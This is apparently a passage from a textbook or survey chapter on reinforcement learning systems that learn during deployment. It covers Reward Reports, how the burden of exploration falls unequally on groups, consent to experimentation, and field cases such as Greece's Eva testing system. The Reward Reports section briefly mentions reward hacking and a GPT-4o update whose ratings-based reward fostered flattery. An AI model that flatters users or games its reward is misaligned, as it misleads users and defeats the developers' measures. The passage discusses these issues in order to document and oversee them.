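The rules conflict most directly here with Behdin and colleagues' argument, which relies partly on changes that nobody can predict. A plan could still cover a response to such changes if it approved a procedure instead of a list of updates, for instance by allowing any update that passes a fixed test and keeps doses within fixed limits. The plan would then depend on the quality of the test, which may not include the new situation either.

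### Reward Reports

Even where no regulator has to approve a change, outsiders and later employees need to know what a system was optimising and why someone altered it. The usual documents, such as model cards, describe a model at one moment, so a series of them may not show why it changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed a document to record this information, which developers would write before release. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a report that they keep revising while the system is in use.

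Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback that a report should track. Lyft's system can illustrate them. Control feedback is the policy's reaction to what it observes, such as where drivers are. Behaviour feedback changes the policy itself, as when completed trips change Lyft's estimates. Exogenous feedback changes the world around the system. For example, drivers might learn which areas get the best trips and start waiting there.

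A Reward Report has six sections:

- system details, including who runs it and whom to contact;
- the intent of the optimisation, including which measures the reward contains, which ones people monitor separately, and known cases of reward hacking;
- its relations with institutions and the people affected, including how they can contest a decision;
- the technical implementation;
- the evaluation, including how far tests before release support conclusions about real use;
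- maintenance, including when to revise the report, which events trigger an earlier revision, and a log of changes and the reasons for them.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote example documentation for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve using feedback from users. They asked, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public use. A model card doesn't have to answer any of these questions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the approach also suits systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning, as long as they adjust to data from their surroundings to pursue a goal.

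A report of this kind might have helped with the GPT-4o update. To complete it, OpenAI would have had to record the new reward from users' ratings, explain why it was added, and name something outside the reward to monitor, such as flattery. But a developer can complete a report without acting on it, and Gilbert and colleagues give worked examples but no evidence that reports change decisions. Developers also can't write an entry for every version of a system like Lyft's, which changes every few seconds. For such a system, the report can document the reward, the update procedure and the conditions for switching it off, while software has to monitor the individual updates.

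## Fairness when the agent learns on people

A learning system can perform well on average while one group suffers most of the harm from its learning. When a system learns in deployment, some people receive worse actions so that others can later receive better ones, and may never benefit themselves. Fairness still means comparing groups' outcomes over time, as it does with simulated people, but the outcomes now include harm from this exploration.

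### Why small groups bear more of the exploration

Suppose a health service treats 90,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B, and an agent needs 500 poor trials in each group to learn which of two treatments suits it. Both groups need the same number because it depends on how much the treatments differ, whatever the size of the group. The chance of receiving a poor trial is then

$$\text{group A: } \frac{500}{90{,}000} \approx 0.6\% \qquad\qquad \text{group B: } \frac{500}{10{,}000} = 5\%$$

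Someone in group B is nine times as likely to receive a poor trial, and group B has fewer people left to benefit from it. If a poor trial lowers a patient's health by 5 points and everyone else in the group gains 1 point from what the agent learned, group A gains an average of 0.97 points per person and group B gains 0.70. A group of 3,000 with the same number of poor trials would gain nothing on average, and a smaller group would be better off if the agent never explored.

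The agent could instead learn one policy for everybody. Suppose the treatments work as follows:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment X succeeds in | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Treatment Y succeeds in | 70% | 75% | 70.5% |

An agent that ignores the groups spreads 500 trials of Y over all 100,000 people, so everyone has the same 0.5% chance of being in one. It then settles on X, which is the worse treatment for group B. About 9,950 people in that group receive X, which leads to roughly 1,490 more failures than Y would have. If the agent had learned about group B separately, its 500 trials of the worse treatment would have caused about 75 extra failures. Exploring equally across everyone therefore does about 20 times as much harm to the smaller group.

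This result depends on the groups responding differently. If X were better for both, learning one policy would cut group B's chance of a poor trial from 5% to 0.5% without making its later results worse. The developer can't tell which case applies without some trials in group B. A sensible compromise is to start from a shared estimate and let each group's results gradually override it.

### Exploring where it is cheapest

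Group size is only one reason exploration can burden groups unequally. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) show that an agent can concentrate exploration on one group simply because that is efficient. They measure the burden as regret, the total amount by which a group's results fall short of what the best available option would have given it.

In the paper's simplest example, two groups of equal size share one poor option, worth 0 on average. Each group also has a better option of its own, worth 0.5 to group A and 0.7 to group B. The agent has to try the shared option often enough to be sure that it is poor. Each try adds 0.5 to the total regret in group A and 0.7 in group B, so an agent that minimises total regret tries it almost entirely on group A, the group with the worse prospects. In simulations with 3,000 people, group B's regret almost stopped rising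 after about 200 people, while group A's continued to rise.

Economists call group B a free rider. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a party who watches someone else's trials can keep its own regret below a fixed limit however long the learning lasts.

Baek and Farias's remedy comes from bargaining theory. They first calculate the regret that each group would have if the agent learned from that group alone. A group's gain, u<sub>g</sub>, is how far sharing information reduces its regret below that level. The fair policy maximises the sum of the logarithms of these gains:

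$$\max \sum_g \log u_g$$

This approach rules out any policy that leaves one group with no benefit from the others, because the logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero. In the simulated example, the approach raised total regret by 4.7%.

They also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. The figures below are relative measures of long-run regret for three racial groups, which the study labels only by letter.

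| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Fair policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C incurred 90% of that regret and gained little from the other groups' data. The fair policy more than tripled group C's gain, from 7.6 to 24.6, and raised total regret by only 1%. Most of the regret taken off group C shifted to group B, whose regret rose more than fourfold but stayed far below what it would have been if group B had learned only from its own data.

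Sharing the burden can reduce the total gain by more than this. In randomly generated problems with three groups, the fair policy lost a median of 7% of the total gain, but in problems with a deliberately skewed structure it lost 33%. The warfarin result was calculated for the very long run, assuming that a simple model fitted to the records is correct, so it can't show what would happen to the first thousand patients in a real trial.

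### Never favouring a worse option

In lending or hiring, people are the options among which the agent chooses, and exploration can mean passing over a better applicant to learn about a worse one. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, studied a rule that forbids this. If p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of choosing an applicant from group i and μ<sub>i</sub> is the average return from that group, then with high probability, in every round,

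$$p_i > p_j \quad \text{only if} \quad \mu_i > \mu_j$$

A lender that already knew the averages could obey this rule without giving anything up, because it would choose the best group anyway. But while a lender is still learning, it has to treat two groups equally until it has strong evidence that one is better.

Uncertainty can also force the lender to treat clearly different groups equally. Suppose its estimates of the repayment rate are 60–70% for one group, 68–78% for a second and 76–86% for a third. The first and third ranges don't overlap, but each overlaps with the second. The lender must therefore treat the second group the same as the first and the same as the third, so it has to treat all three equally.

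Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair algorithm choosing among k groups may need on the order of k³ rounds before it does much better than choosing at random. Without the fairness rule, about k rounds are enough, so with ten groups the rule multiplies the learning time by roughly 100. In the hard case, the groups' averages are spread evenly over a fixed range, so neighbouring groups differ by about 1/k. Detecting that difference takes about k² observations of each group, and a lender that has to choose equally among k groups needs about k³ rounds to collect them.

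The result assumes that the expected return correctly measures what an applicant deserves. If past discrimination has made a group poorer and less likely to repay, the rule lets a lender favour other groups once it has enough evidence. The rule also doesn't require equal lending rates.

### The slowdown when actions have later effects

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) extended the rule to decisions that change later situations. For example, a firm's hiring affects who applies next year. The extended rule compares actions by their Q-values, so it allows a short-term sacrifice for a larger long-term gain.

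They prove that learning can then become impractically slow. Their example is a row of states like Wagenmaker and colleagues' combination lock, except that a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. Only the last state can have a higher reward than the others. Until the agent has seen that reward, it can't know whether the two actions are equally good, so under the rule it must choose between them at random. With 20 states, it needs 19 forward moves in a row to reach the last one, which takes about a million steps on average. Without the rule, an agent could go forward every time and get there in 19 steps.

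Jabbari and colleagues tried two weaker rules. One lets the agent choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one. If the permitted difference is 10 percentage points, the number of steps in the example still grows like 1.67<sup>n</sup> with n states, or about 27,000 for 20 states. The other lets the agent favour an action as long as it isn't much worse than the alternatives. The learning time then no longer grows exponentially with the number of states, but with two actions it still grows roughly like

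$$2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

This is about 1,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and about 10<sup>30</sup> when it is 0.99. Reuel and Ma describe this version as learnable in polynomial time, which is true only if the agent's planning horizon is fixed.

These are worst cases, and few real problems have their only useful information at the end of such a row. But they show that a fairness rule can make everyone worse off for a long time, because every group receives poor actions while the agent acts at random.

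Jabbari and colleagues argue that suspending the rule during training could let the agent badly mistreat the people it trains on, especially if training never ends. Exempting a small share of decisions doesn't solve the problem either. If the rule covers 95% of decisions, the other 5% could all concern the same 5% of the population. In the health example, exempting 10% of decisions could leave everyone in group B unprotected.

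### When another group's presence does harm

In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) found a case in which adding data from a majority makes a minority worse off, even though the same policy would be best for both groups.

In one example, a navigation app sends drivers across one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and the other 5% can use either. The app explores with a common method called optimism under uncertainty, which gives extra credit to options with little data.

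When everyone uses the app, it has plenty of data on the top bridge and much less on the bottom one, so it routes the drivers who have a choice to the bottom bridge to learn more. If only the minority used the app, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would route those drivers to the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority when the top bridge is faster and helps it when the bottom bridge is faster.

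Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of these two results. In their example, the two bridges differ by 1/√T for T drivers, which is too little to reliably tell which bridge is better, even from T observations. An algorithm that does well in one case must therefore do badly in the other.

The harm in this example is tiny, however. Suppose there are a million drivers and the reward is arriving on time, which has a probability of 50% over one bridge and 49.9% over the other. About 2,500 of the drivers have a choice. Even if the app sent all of them over the worse bridge, it would cause about 2.5 extra late arrivals. Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. They show that another group's presence does no harm if the difference stays fixed and the app runs long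 enough.

Raghavan and colleagues also found a condition under which the problem nearly disappears. If people's circumstances vary enough, an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest performs almost as well as any other, because that variation provides the information it would otherwise have to get by exploring. The proof assumes that rewards follow a linear formula and that random variation affects every feature of every option. The two-bridge example has no such variation, because most drivers have only one route. A developer also can't count on such variation in a small group whose members nearly all receive the same treatment.

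### When learning on users is an experiment

None of these calculations accounts for whether people agreed to take part. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, point out that large-scale experiments on users are not new, but that AI systems have begun to run them autonomously. They consider the ethical questions urgent because such systems affect services that large populations depend on, including transport. Microsoft's page for a related research project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*, adds that there has been very little public debate about how these experiments are designed or whom they affect.

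Legal definitions don't settle what counts as an experiment. The main US rules on research with human subjects define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that tests two versions of a product on its customers can say this definition doesn't apply because it only wants to improve the product, but that purpose makes no difference to the customer who gets the worse version.

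A more useful test of whether an agent is experimenting on people is whether it chose an action partly to learn from it. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, who would always prefer the action that looks best now. By this test, a system that gives each person its best current option and records the result is learning without experimenting, while one that picks a random action 5% of the time is experimenting on those occasions. Lyft ran an experiment when it switched whole regions between two matching methods, but not when it corrected an estimate after an ordinary trip.

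Clinical trials offer a model for the second kind of system. Participants know they may be assigned a treatment at random, they can withdraw, and an independent committee reviews the plan beforehand. Doctors also usually need to be uncertain which treatment is better. Thompson sampling is in tension with this last condition, because it sometimes picks an option that is probably worse, given the data so far.

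When a mistake could cause serious harm, the comparison supports at least three duties for the developer: tell people that the system may give them an option it doesn't rate highest, let them decline without losing the service, and have someone outside the team approve the range of actions the system may try. In the health example, a notice to group B should give the group's 5% chance of a poor trial, since the overall figure of 1% would mislead its members. For an app that reminds people to brush their teeth, a short notice and a way to turn off the reminders may be enough.

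The model fits less well in other respects. A trial has an end date and a list of treatments, while a system that never stops learning may have neither. Some actions also affect people who never signed up, such as drivers near an experimental car. Consent can also make the burden less equal. If half of group B refuses, the 500 poor trials fall on the remaining 5,000 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of receiving one. If the agent stops learning about group B instead, the group may end up with the policy that suits group A.

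People can also stop taking part without formally refusing, as HeartSteps users might if the app sent too many suggestions. Reuel and Ma make a similar point about groups, noting that minority creators may leave a video platform that promotes them too little, which makes its content less varied. In both cases, the system loses the data that would have shown the problem.

Defenders of online experiments rightly point out that a company that gives every customer an untested new version exposes all of them to its faults, though few people would call that an experiment. Trying the version on 500 customers first exposes far fewer. That justifies careful comparisons, but not keeping them secret or letting the same group take part in most of them.

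### Who gained and who lost in the field

A bias test done before release may not describe later versions of an adaptive algorithm. Just Tech's *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* claims that such algorithms can't be tested for bias, but a developer can still record how many exploratory actions each group receives and how each group fares. Three field projects give some idea of what these records could show.

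In the summer and autumn of 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Eva kept learning while in use, estimating infection rates for different types of traveller from recent test results. It sent most tests to the types with the highest estimates and used some to learn about types with little data. Bastani and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2021, estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on countries' published case figures. These comparisons rely on modelling, because Greece did not run the other policies alongside Eva.

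Those who benefited from Eva included everyone an undetected traveller might otherwise have infected. The burden fell on the travellers who were tested. Learning the infection rate among 300 arrivals takes about as many tests as among 3,000, so a much larger share of the smaller group has to be tested. A swab is a minor burden, and an infected traveller may benefit from knowing. But travellers can't easily refuse a border check, so the case for Eva rests on public health and oversight rather than consent. Its headline results give the number of infections found but don't show how the burden was divided.

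The evidence on who gained is clearer for a mathematics tutor that Ruan and colleagues described in 2024. The software taught children about volume through a story, and a reinforcement learning policy chose what kind of help to give. The policy learned from pupils in one study and performed similarly when the team tested it on a different population. In both studies, the pupils with the lowest scores beforehand benefited most. This encouraging result shows that adapting to individuals can narrow a gap. The pupils in the second study used a policy that had already been learned, so they did not go through its early trial and error.

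ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, many of whom gradually stop listening. Health workers can phone only some of them personally. Mate and colleagues built a system to choose whom to call each week and tested it for seven weeks with 23,003 participants. It reduced the drop in listening by about 30% compared with the existing practice. The system had learned offline, using earlier records to estimate how mothers respond, so nobody in the study received a call merely to help it learn.

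The system could still treat people unequally, because calling one mother means not calling another. Suppose a call raises one mother's chance of listening by 20 percentage points and another's by only 5, perhaps because she shares a phone with her husband. A system that maximises total listening will always call the first, although the second may need the advice more. The 30% figure is an average, so it can't show whether this happened.

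Small trials can rarely answer such questions. Oralytics had usable data from 72 people. A group that made up a tenth of them would have had about seven members, far too few to show whether the algorithm served that group worse.
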